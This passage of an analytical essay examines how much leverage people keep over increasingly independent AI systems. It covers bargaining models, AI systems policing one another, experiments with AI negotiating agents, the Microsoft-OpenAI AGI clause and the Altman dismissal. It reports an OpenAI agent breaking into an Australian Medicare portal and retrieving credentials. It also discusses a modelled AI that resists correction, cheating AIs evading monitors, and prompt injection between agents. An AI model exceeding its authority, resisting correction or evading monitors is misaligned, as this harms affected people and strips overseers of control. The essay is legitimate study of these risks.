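Now suppose that the AI gives no weight to people's welfare and could produce 100 with all the resources and full human cooperation. If θ is 0.5, it makes 50 without people, so it is better off giving them a quarter of the resources and making 75 with their cooperation. If θ is 0.9, it makes 90 alone and would reject 75. The most it would concede is a tenth of the resources, which leaves people with about half their old welfare. But if people can also inflict damage worth 20, a breakdown leaves the AI with 70, so it would accept 75.

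A bargain that keeps people above their old standard is therefore possible only if x_h is less than 1 − θ + γ.

| AI independence (θ) | Cost people can impose (γ) | Upper limit on what the AI would concede (1 − θ + γ) | Share people need (x_h) | Is such a bargain possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | Yes |

The model also includes a minimum share that people need to keep working at all. This share is 0.05 throughout the table, so it never determines the result. In the last row, the AI would make 90 if people did not exist but makes at most 75 with them. Mohseni doesn't count this relationship as mutually beneficial, and it is closer to deterrence.

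Making the AI ten times as capable doesn't change the first two rows, because its output with people and its output without them both grow tenfold. The last row changes if people can still inflict damage worth only 20. That is now 2 percent of the AI's full output, so it would concede at most 0.12. People would be safe only if they also needed much less, for example if s rose to 10 and x_h fell to 0.1. At full independence, s would have to exceed 50.

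The parties may not reach a bargain that benefits both sides, even when one is possible. Suppose θ is 0.5, a breakdown would leave people with half their old welfare, and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. People then end up with roughly that half, although the AI could have given them far more. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values. A bargain that left both sides better off was possible in 62 percent of them, but the parties reached one in only 37 percent when the AI had no concern for people. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities.

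As in Nash's theory, a review clause helps only if it changes one of these quantities. For example, a right to disconnect a data centre would raise γ.

### Halting early and controlling a chokepoint

In another version of the model, people can halt the move to more independent AI after a first period and keep the terms they have. This revision right works only while people still have the power to stop the change. Because of the same commitment problem, they will use it if they expect worse terms later, even when continuing could have made both sides better off.

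Giving the AI some concern for people doesn't necessarily prevent wasteful halts. In Mohseni's numerical example, people halt wastefully in 65 percent of the cases he computed when the AI puts no weight on their welfare, and in 86 percent when the weight is 0.8. The more considerate AI offers better terms in the first period, so people have more to lose by going on. The wasteful halts disappear only when the weight is very close to 1. A binding promise about the second period would also prevent them, but the AI may later be able to outwit whoever is supposed to enforce the promise.

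This section has so far treated people as a single party, but in practice leverage belongs to whoever controls a chokepoint, an input that the AI cannot get from anyone else. Suppose the operator needs a site for its data centre and twenty regions could each provide one. Although the operator can't do without a site, the regions undercut one another until the winner is no better off than it would be without the deal. If they bargained jointly, they would have leverage.

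Mohseni also computes a case in which 5 percent of the population control the chips and other inputs that the AI depends on. This group stays above its old standard until the AI is 92 percent independent, even if the AI doesn't care about them. To do the same, everyone else needs the AI to put a weight of 0.81 on their welfare when it is only half independent. Most of this gap follows from his assumption that the majority have less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. When he gives the majority the same bargaining power and conflict losses as the small group, they need no concern from the AI at half independence. Still, the example is a good reason not to treat a country's control of chip factories as leverage for all its citizens.

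The mathematics shows what follows if people lose leverage, but not that they will lose it. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less, gains bargaining power, and becomes harder to damage relative to its output, while conflict does people more harm. New kinds of human work might keep appearing, in which case θ need not approach 1. His benchmark is also modest, because a region that is slightly better off than before AI passes even if the operator keeps nearly all of an enormous gain.

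### Comparative advantage

Economists have a standard reason to expect that people will keep some leverage. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people may have well-paid work even if AI is better at every task, because the computing power to run it is limited. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either $1,000 worth of drug research or timetables for ten bus routes, and a person needs an hour to write one timetable. Using the computer for one timetable means giving up $100 worth of research, so it is worth paying a person up to $100 to write it instead.

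Smith's case for plentiful jobs depends on computing staying scarce. If computing becomes so plentiful that another hour of it adds only $5 of research, the most anyone would pay the person is 50 cents. Mohseni reports that Smith allows for a worse case, in which energy can be turned into more computing and it becomes profitable to starve people to build more AI. In a 2026 repost of the essay, Smith stresses that he had called plentiful jobs possible, not certain.

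*Why I'm worried about job loss* objects that comparative advantage implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage keeps θ below 1, but people with no other leverage need 1 − θ to be larger than x_h. They must also be able to capture the value of their work, which is difficult if millions of others can do the same work, such as writing bus timetables. Comparative advantage is therefore a good reason to expect some human work to remain useful, but a much weaker reason to expect that losing it would worry the operator at a review.

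### Law, property and contracts

People who own enough may not need to work. Mohseni describes a 2009 proposal by the economist Robin Hanson in which people live on retirement income from their property, under a law that all parties accept. For Hanson, the important thing is that people and AI systems share this law, even if they don't share values.

Property law might still protect people who lack power, because the powerful need it too. An AI company that relies on the courts to protect its data centres from rivals may hesitate to let the state confiscate pensions. This resembles Levinson's point that procedures last because everyone expects to need them again. But states have often protected some people's property while seizing other people's, and a company could want strong property rights for companies and weak ones for pensioners.

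Someone also has to enforce the law. Mohseni argues that if people no longer have leverage, the enforcer is either another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself, so people have to trust that instead. He models what happens if AI systems police one another. Suppose law-abiding systems leave a quarter of their resources to people, while cheating systems keep everything unless monitors catch them and take half. Cheating systems then keep more on average than law-abiding ones if monitors catch fewer than half of them. If the monitors come from the same population, they also become less reliable as cheating spreads. If they catch 90 percent of cheats when cheating is rare, cheating dies out when fewer than about 44 percent of the systems cheat and takes over when more do. This assumes that systems that keep more resources multiply faster, which developers could prevent by retiring the cheats.

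Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), propose giving AI systems rights as well as duties. They worry that people and capable AI systems are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would prefer peace. A treaty not to attack would not help, because nobody would be left to bring a suit after a successful attack. They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Each trade would be small enough for a court to enforce, and a long series of trades would be worth more than a single attack.

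In an invented example, an AI system gains 10 a year from trading with people and weights each year nine tenths as much as the year before. Trading forever is worth 100 to it, so it would not attack for a one-off gain of 60. If people have less to offer and the yearly gain falls to 5, trading is worth only 50, and the system gains more by attacking. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than many commentators do, partly because of comparative advantage. But as Mohseni notes, they set aside the most capable AI systems, which may need nothing from people. Contract rights could help people use their leverage while it lasts, but would not replace it.

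### AI with limited wants

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett argues for giving AI agents legal autonomy instead of trying to control them. According to Mohseni, he also points out that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. If it wants only limited resources, and economic growth makes people inexpensive to support, it could leave them alone without giving up much.

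Mohseni agrees with much of this. If people lose nothing from a breakdown, they keep their old standard even when the AI has no use for them. How much an AI must care about people also depends heavily on whether its wants are limited. He looked at cases in which the AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could do people serious harm. The median weight it had to put on their welfare was 0.98 if it valued resources more as it became more capable, and 0.51 if it did not.

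But people may also want the power to correct the AI. An AI could easily feed everyone and still resist correction, because correction might stop it from reaching its goal. In Mohseni's model, the more effectively people can correct the AI, the more it has to care about them before it accepts correction. Because a revision right is a power of correction, an operator might gladly raise the region's share every year but strongly oppose a clause that lets the region switch off the operator's systems.

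### Control by accountable people

Mohseni cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who expects AI systems to remain subservient however intelligent they become, because people set their goals. If LeCun is right, people don't have to bargain with these systems.

People in the region still have to bargain with whoever controls the machines. The region's operator is a company whose human managers answer to shareholders and have little reason to share the gains with a region they no longer need. Accountability to voters would be better, but it too depends on what voters can do when officials ignore them. Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can hold up when a government gets much of its money from sources other than its citizens. Drago and Laine still doubt that institutions alone would be stable, and they want to spread AI tools widely and keep people economically useful for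 as long as possible. They prefer this to handing control to a single government project, which could leave nobody able to hold that project to its promises.

They also think AI may eventually help people coordinate so well that economic pressure would matter much less, but they expect the loss of jobs to come first. They concede that incentives do not determine what a society does, since cultures and governments are slow to change. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long institutions can resist a steady incentive to ignore the people they serve, and a few decades of experience with oil states is not enough to resolve it.

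### Dependence on human work so far

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also assume that this progress will make people much less necessary. There was little sign of that when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025, since labour's share of American GDP had stayed around 60 percent for over a century.

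Some successful AI products have also kept people involved. According to Drago and Laine, Cursor was the fastest-growing AI start-up in 2025, and its coding tool left programmers more in charge than many less successful rivals did.

This suggests that θ was still low for the economy as a whole, so most people had leverage through their work. But the evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and it is little help in predicting how long that leverage will last.

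If *The Intelligence Curse* is right, companies will first freeze entry-level hiring and later lay off more senior staff. Total employment could then look healthy for some time while young people struggled to find work. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple simulation in which wages rise at first, while people do the tasks that machines can't, and then collapse before automation is complete. We would therefore expect healthy wages early on both in that scenario and in one where people remain necessary indefinitely.

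The pace of technical progress gives some reason for concern. In 2025, Drago and Laine estimated that AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability. They used data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can do, and thought algorithmic breakthroughs were very likely to speed up progress. If task length doubled twice as often as they assumed, the same progress would take about three and a half years. However, well-defined software tasks are easier to automate than most work, and Drago and Laine expect jobs that depend on vague goals and local knowledge to take longer.

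Employment figures alone are thus a poor warning of lost leverage. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI systems still depend on people for what they need, such as labour, chips and power. Kulveit and colleagues would track AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, along with the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. A region could test each year which services its own staff can still run without the operator, and for how long.

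## Experiments with AI agents as negotiators and advisers

A region that has lost its engineers could use AI systems to audit the operator's accounts, draft a demand and argue for it at the review. Whether this would favour the weaker side is disputed. One hypothesis is that AI gives weak parties expertise and coordination that only strong parties could previously afford, and another is that it mainly benefits whichever side has the better system. Experiments since 2025 are relevant to both hypotheses, though most involve small purchases or invented contracts rather than revisions to an existing agreement.

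### Cheap bargaining for everyone

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* sets out the hopeful view of AI agents as negotiators. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and its neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining took little time and money. It rarely does, because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier expects personal AI agents, which act on a person's behalf, to do most of this work for pennies. If a factory wanted to raise its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for their consent. For people who can't afford a good agent, he suggests that governments pay for a basic one, much as they pay for public defenders.

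Such agents would help the region notice a problem, settle on a demand and reach the forum, but they would do less to increase its leverage. The residents in Krier's example can name a price only because the factory needs their consent, and he accepts that society has to decide beforehand who has the right to refuse. He concedes that easier bargaining doesn't solve the commitment problem, though he thinks public records and automated audits would make it politically damaging for a government to break its promises. These tools would make broken promises easier to see, but Pennsylvania's council of censors saw the legislature's violations clearly and could not stop them.

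According to *Agentic Inequality* (2025), contests between people are turning into contests between their agents, which creates a new source of inequality. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, expects agents to make bargaining much cheaper but says the results will depend partly on how capable each agent is. Both hypotheses could be true. A region that gets its first competent agent might do better than it did without one and still lose ground to an operator with a stronger agent.

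In either case, the fallbacks limit what a good agent can win. In year ten, the region's fallback is 5 and the other side's is 60, which leaves 35 of the gain of 100 to bargain over. The region could therefore get anywhere from 5 to 40, depending on how well its agent negotiates.

Large companies have been among the first to benefit. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2022 Walmart began using an automated platform to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. MIT Sloan (2026) names Maersk and Vodafone as other users. The platform lowered the cost of bargaining, which gave Walmart, the larger party, the practical capacity to reopen many small contracts.

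### A marketplace run by agents

In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had AI agents trade real belongings for 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how each person got a budget of $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted listings and haggled without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of the market, only one of which counted. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

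The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus represented the seller, and for $2.45 less when Opus represented the buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each.

The people who got worse deals hardly noticed. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was even-handed, people rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. If they had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

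The participants were unusually well placed to spot the difference, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four runs before they answered. A region at a review would see only the deal its own agent made. But the participants were colleagues trading inexpensive things, and they probably cared more about getting the right snowboard than about saving a few dollars. A region with millions at stake would have more reason to check its agent's work, if it had someone able to do so. The fairness average may also hide some complaints, because the two ends of the scale stood for unfairness to opposite parties, so complaints in both directions would cancel out.

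### What gives an agent the advantage

Simulated negotiations help to explain such gaps. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate prices for electronics, vehicles and property. Compared with deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, buyers with a weaker model paid 1 to 2 percent more, and sellers with a weaker model received 7 to 14 percent less. Because a seller's costs stay the same, its profit would fall by a larger percentage. The comparison covers only 39 cases that every pairing settled, and the models are now old.

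Some buyers' agents revealed their budgets when the seller asked, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then based its offers on that figure, and the buyer sometimes paid more than the list price. An agent that revealed that the region's fallback was only 5 could do similar damage. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) criticizes most tests of negotiating agents for measuring how often they reach a deal and what it is worth, but not what an agent owes a client who has trusted it with private information and the authority to sign.

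The more capable model doesn't always negotiate the larger share. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract in which only the buyer knew how strong demand was. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The more capable model tended to get a larger share when both models came from the same company, but this pattern didn't hold between companies. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept 27 percent of the gain when it sold to other companies' leading models, while Google's Gemini took 67 percent as a buyer. If the region's share of the 35 varied as widely, the region would end up with about 14 in one case and 28 in the other.

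Capability mattered more for avoiding unprofitable contracts. In 19.2 percent of negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one party. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that a contract is profitable before anyone signs it. This gives some support to Krier's publicly funded agents, because even a less capable model with such a check could avoid the worst mistakes for its client.

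How patient each side was supposed to be had the largest influence on how the models divided the gain, accounting for 90 percent of the variation that the experimental conditions produced. A client can tell its agent to bargain as if it were more patient than the client really is. But in the experiment each agent knew the other's stated patience and had no reason to doubt it. An operator that runs the region's hospital scheduling would know how long the region could really wait.

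Skill in writing instructions can also affect the outcome. Vaccaro and colleagues organised a competition at MIT in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times, or more than 180,000 in the published version, according to MIT Sloan. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals but claimed less value in each one, while dominant agents claimed more. Some contestants also used prompt injection, feeding the other agent text that makes it act against its client's wishes.

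In Anthropic's marketplace, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect once the researchers accounted for sellers' higher asking prices. This may be because the MIT contestants had several days to test and rewrite their final instructions, whereas Anthropic's employees explained what they wanted in less than ten minutes. If so, an operator that employs specialists to instruct the model would still have an advantage even if both sides had the same one.

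*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses another remedy, certifying agents so that each deals only with others of similar ability. This could work for someone selling a bicycle, who can wait for another buyer, but the region can't choose a different operator for this review. The paper says agents could also reduce some inequalities, such as the power that online platforms have over their users.

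### A contract that works between people but not between agents

People sometimes take less than they could in a negotiation. Yao and colleagues tested whether contracts that benefit from this restraint still work between AI agents. They used the hold-up problem described earlier, in which a supplier can spend $8k adapting equipment to raise its value to one customer from $10k to $22k.

The economists Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz had already run the same game with people, for smaller sums, in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (2011). Yao and colleagues ran the game with two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and instructed them to maximise their own side's profit. They also added a version with no contract that only mentioned $15k as a common price for such equipment. The models played 96 games under each contract in each of three pairings, or 1,440 in all.

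| Contract | What happens after the seller decides whether to adapt | Human pairs that invested | AI pairs that invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The buyer offers any price | 41.5% | 0% |
| None, but the rules mention $15k | The buyer offers any price | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale goes ahead at $15k | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option without renegotiation | The buyer pays $15k or there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
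| Renegotiable option | The buyer pays $15k or offers another price | 67.2% | 0% |

The renegotiable option raised investment among people by more than half, even though the buyer could ignore it and offer almost nothing. It did not change how much the AI agents invested. In one game, the selling agent explained that the buyer would gain more by declining the option and offering about zero, whether or not the equipment was adapted.

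No seller adapted the equipment under this contract, so the games could not show how a buyer would treat one that did. To test this, Yao and colleagues told separate buyer agents that the seller had already paid for the adaptation. Every buyer offered $1k or less for equipment worth $22k (or $66k in a version with tripled amounts), so the sellers were right to expect nothing in return for adapting it.

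The sellers' behaviour did not depend on the instruction to maximise profit. The researchers tested two wordings without it, one of which still described the payoffs as profits. With both wordings, every seller still adapted under the option without renegotiation, and none did under the renegotiable option or without a contract.

The researchers also tested whether the agents were repeating a textbook lesson that options protect investment. They changed the numbers so that the buyer would use the option even if the seller did nothing, which made adapting a waste of money. None of the 48 sellers in these games adapted, so they were apparently following the payoffs.

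Hoppe and Schmitz attributed the rise from 41.5 to 67.2 percent to the contract acting as a benchmark for what each side felt entitled to. Concern for the other side's payoff could lead a buyer to pay a decent price, but it should do so equally with or without a renegotiable option, since the buyer sets the price in both cases. For the agents, neither the option price nor the mention of $15k acted as such a benchmark, which is a narrower difference from people than lacking a sense of fairness.

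Such benchmarks could also restrain the operator at the region's review. A human manager might find it hard to defend cutting the region's share from 55 to 22.5, but an agent bargaining for the operator may feel no such reluctance. It would still have to consider what angry residents might do in response.

However, each game was a single encounter with very few moves, and the instructions said the parties would never meet again, whereas the region and its operator deal with each other for decades while other regions watch. Agents also follow theory less closely in longer negotiations. Those that Liang and Xu studied took an average of three rounds to agree, when theory predicted 1.25. The human results come from a separate laboratory experiment, and the main AI results come from only two models. Still, the study shows that a contract term's success among people is weak evidence that it will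 work between agents.

Another part of the study shows how a party can waste its leverage. A buyer's agent invested and then made a final offer to a simple pricing program that would accept $500 or more. Opus and Sol always chose the best investment and offered $500. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, gave up about 23 percent and about 65 percent of the profit they could have made, mostly by offering far more than necessary.

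When Yao and colleagues told the smaller models exactly how the program would respond, these losses fell to about 4 and 27 percent. Knowing the other side's limit made up for much of the smaller models' weakness. An auditor who can establish what the operator would earn elsewhere might therefore help the region more than a better negotiating agent would.

### Group decisions and persuasion

Before the region negotiates, its towns, hospitals and treasury have to agree on a demand. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues studied AI help with this kind of task in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups wrote their opinions on political questions, and an AI system drafted a statement it predicted the group would endorse. The members criticised the draft and the system revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the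 system's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

The participants did not have to divide money among themselves. Commuters who want lower fares and hospitals that want more staff compete for the same funds, and a well-written statement may only postpone their dispute. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI advisers, coaches and delegates in group negotiations, points out that nearly all the evidence on people working with AI comes from tasks in which one person's result doesn't depend on other people's choices.

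There is also little evidence so far that groups of agents find much better deals than groups of people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared several leading models with 216 people in the same trading games and found similar total gains. This is compatible with Krier's hypothesis, which depends more on agents being cheap and available to everyone than on their being better negotiators. But it suggests that a region with capable human negotiators would not lose much by using them instead of agents.

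Persuasive AI could help either the region or the operator. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The region's council could use such a system to unite residents behind a demand. The operator, which already writes to every household about the water bill, could use one to convince each town separately that its offer was generous. The supplier of the system that drafts the region's common position would have an even better opportunity to influence that position.

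### Losses that fall on other firms

Some harms would remain even if everyone had an excellent agent. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which workers are also customers. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings, but the resulting loss of sales falls on every firm in the industry.

In an invented example, a worker costs 10 and the AI that replaces her costs 3, so her employer saves 7. She recovers 30 percent of her lost income elsewhere, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so her dismissal costs the industry 3.5 in sales. If there are ten equal firms, her employer's share of that loss is only 0.35. Suppose the added cost of automating each further job rises steadily from 0 for the first job to 10 for the last. Every firm will then automate 66.5 percent of its jobs, the point at which the added cost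 reaches 6.65. The ten owners' combined profit would be highest if each firm automated 35 percent.

If all ten firms stop automating at 35 percent, each gains 0.61 per job compared with no automation. If they all go to 66.5 percent, each gains only 0.12. But a firm that goes to 66.5 percent while the other nine stop at 35 gains 1.11, so each firm has a reason to break an agreement to stop there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement among the firms would enforce itself. Making negotiation cheaper would not change this.

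Their result concerns bargaining between firms, but some of the reasoning applies to agents that bargain for workers. An agent for one firm's staff could press the firm to take account of the wages they would lose, which might well slow automation. But each dismissal also costs the other nine firms 3.15 in sales, and the deal would ignore this loss because neither the firm nor its staff would bear it.

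Krier assumes that courts would enforce the contracts that agents make, and an enforceable agreement among all ten firms would solve the problem in this model. But each firm would prefer to stay out while the others signed, so someone would have to compel the firms to join. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas instead favour a tax on automation. In the example, a tax of 3.15 on each automated job would bring every firm down to 35 percent. Workers' agents could campaign for such a tax, but only a government could impose it, and automation may reduce its need to listen to workers.

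## AI agreements now in force: who can reopen them and with what means

People still negotiate the most important agreements about AI themselves rather than through agents. The parties include some of the world's richest companies and several governments. They are far better equipped than the region, but they have to get past the same five steps to change an agreement.

### The clause on artificial general intelligence

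Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when a non-profit board controlled the company and named humanity as its main beneficiary. Microsoft got a licence to OpenAI's technology, but the licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built such a system.

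This was an unusually strong revision right, because the board could end Microsoft's claim to the most valuable technology without Microsoft's consent. It was also vague, so a declaration would probably have ended in court. "Most economically valuable work" might mean just over half of it or nearly all of it, and it is unclear how to count a system that drafts contracts well but can't do plumbing repairs. In 2023 the companies reportedly added a second test, based on whether a system could earn about $100 billion in profit.

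The clause still gave OpenAI leverage, even if OpenAI never built AGI or claimed to have built it. Suppose Microsoft's access was worth 100 to it, and it saw a one-in-five chance that the board would declare AGI and win the lawsuit. Microsoft would then lose 20 on average because of the clause, so it should accept any concession worth less than 20 to remove the clause.

Microsoft also had leverage. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn OpenAI's commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft got a stake worth about $135 billion, a promise that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of its cloud services, and a licence that covered AGI. The agreement also required an independent panel to verify any declaration that AGI had been reached.

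Microsoft and OpenAI revised the terms again six months later, and OpenAI (2026) published the main terms on 27 April. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud as part of a $50 billion arrangement, and *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft had considered suing for breach of contract. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, so the amendment partly permitted something already under way.

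| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Nobody, as the clause is gone |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2030, AGI excluded | Until 2032, AGI included | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until 2030, AGI excluded | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
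| OpenAI's sales through other clouds | Mostly barred | Mostly barred until the panel verifies AGI | Allowed, but products normally launch on Microsoft's cloud first |

*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described a revision in July, but it involved the same loss of exclusivity as the April deal and was probably that deal.

By the time Microsoft gave up its exclusivity, a verified declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended both that exclusivity and Microsoft's 20 percent share of OpenAI's sales, though Microsoft would have kept its licence. Microsoft therefore gave up something it might have lost anyway and secured the payments. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times. OpenAI never used the AGI clause, but it gave the clause up in exchange for an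 end to Microsoft's exclusivity.

Both companies also had a lot to lose from a breakdown. *Microsoft (NASDAQ* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. According to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026), Microsoft is now building leading models of its own. These should give it a better fallback in the next negotiation.

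The exclusion of AGI was supposed to keep the technology under the control of a board that served humanity, and OpenAI exchanged what remained of it for commercial freedom. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, had reviewed the 2025 restructuring and did not block it, but ordinary people had no say. They may not have lost much, because the clause was so vague that it might never have held up in court. Still, a beneficiary who relies on someone else to hold a revision right risks having it traded away.

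### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

The same board could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 four of its six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman a job. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, and one of the four directors, signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because they expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that he would come back under a new board that kept only one of the four directors.

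The board had managed the early steps, though noticing problems wasn't easy for it. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The board's main difficulty was that it had little leverage. If the staff had left for Microsoft, the board would have controlled a company with almost nobody to run it. Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to the existing models, so even closing OpenAI would not have stopped the work.

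Some of this weakness was avoidable. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal. According to the summary of its findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, the board acted within its broad discretion but moved quickly, without a full inquiry or advance notice to the people most affected, and did not expect to destabilise the company. Directors who had explained their reasons and lined up a permanent successor might have kept more of the staff on their side. The employees had no legal right to choose their chief executive but got the one they wanted, much as Latin American water companies won new terms that their contracts didn't entitle them to.

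### The Medicare portal

Governments have the right to revise the terms on which AI companies operate, since they can change the law. To use that right well, they have to find out what the companies' systems are doing.

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. An agent running on the model broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. It dates the access to 19 June in Australian time, while the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 June.

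| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | 55 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, from the second day, part of the Australian government |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training runs after its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. It told Australia by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Altman earlier in September and that, according to Marles, Altman did not mention the incident. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

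The government also lost time. Its staff checked the inbox once a day, rated the incident low-impact and took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. A legal duty to notify might have eliminated most of OpenAI's 29-day delay, but it could not have shortened the 55 days before anyone noticed.

Australia also depended on OpenAI for an account of what had happened, though officials were checking their own logs at the same time. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or similar keys), and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September said the same. OpenAI's later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, but says OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's medical records had been accessed.

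Once the incident was public, the government had considerable leverage. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for both the access and the response. The company also promised money for cyber defences and a local task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). It acted within three weeks of the email, presumably because it wanted to keep doing business in Australia and expected new laws.

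Those laws will take longer. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. It plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. But the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no such duty. Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

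### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had stronger legal means of getting information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require them to hand over documents. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

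Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. If those five days are counted from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August.

It is doubtful whether these rules would have covered the same incident on a European portal. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release, and OpenAI did not intend to release this one. The breach might also have been too minor to count as a serious incident. A company also can't report a breach it doesn't know about, and the Commission would have to suspect something before it knew which records to demand. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so there is little evidence yet of how well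 it can use them.

### The White House accord

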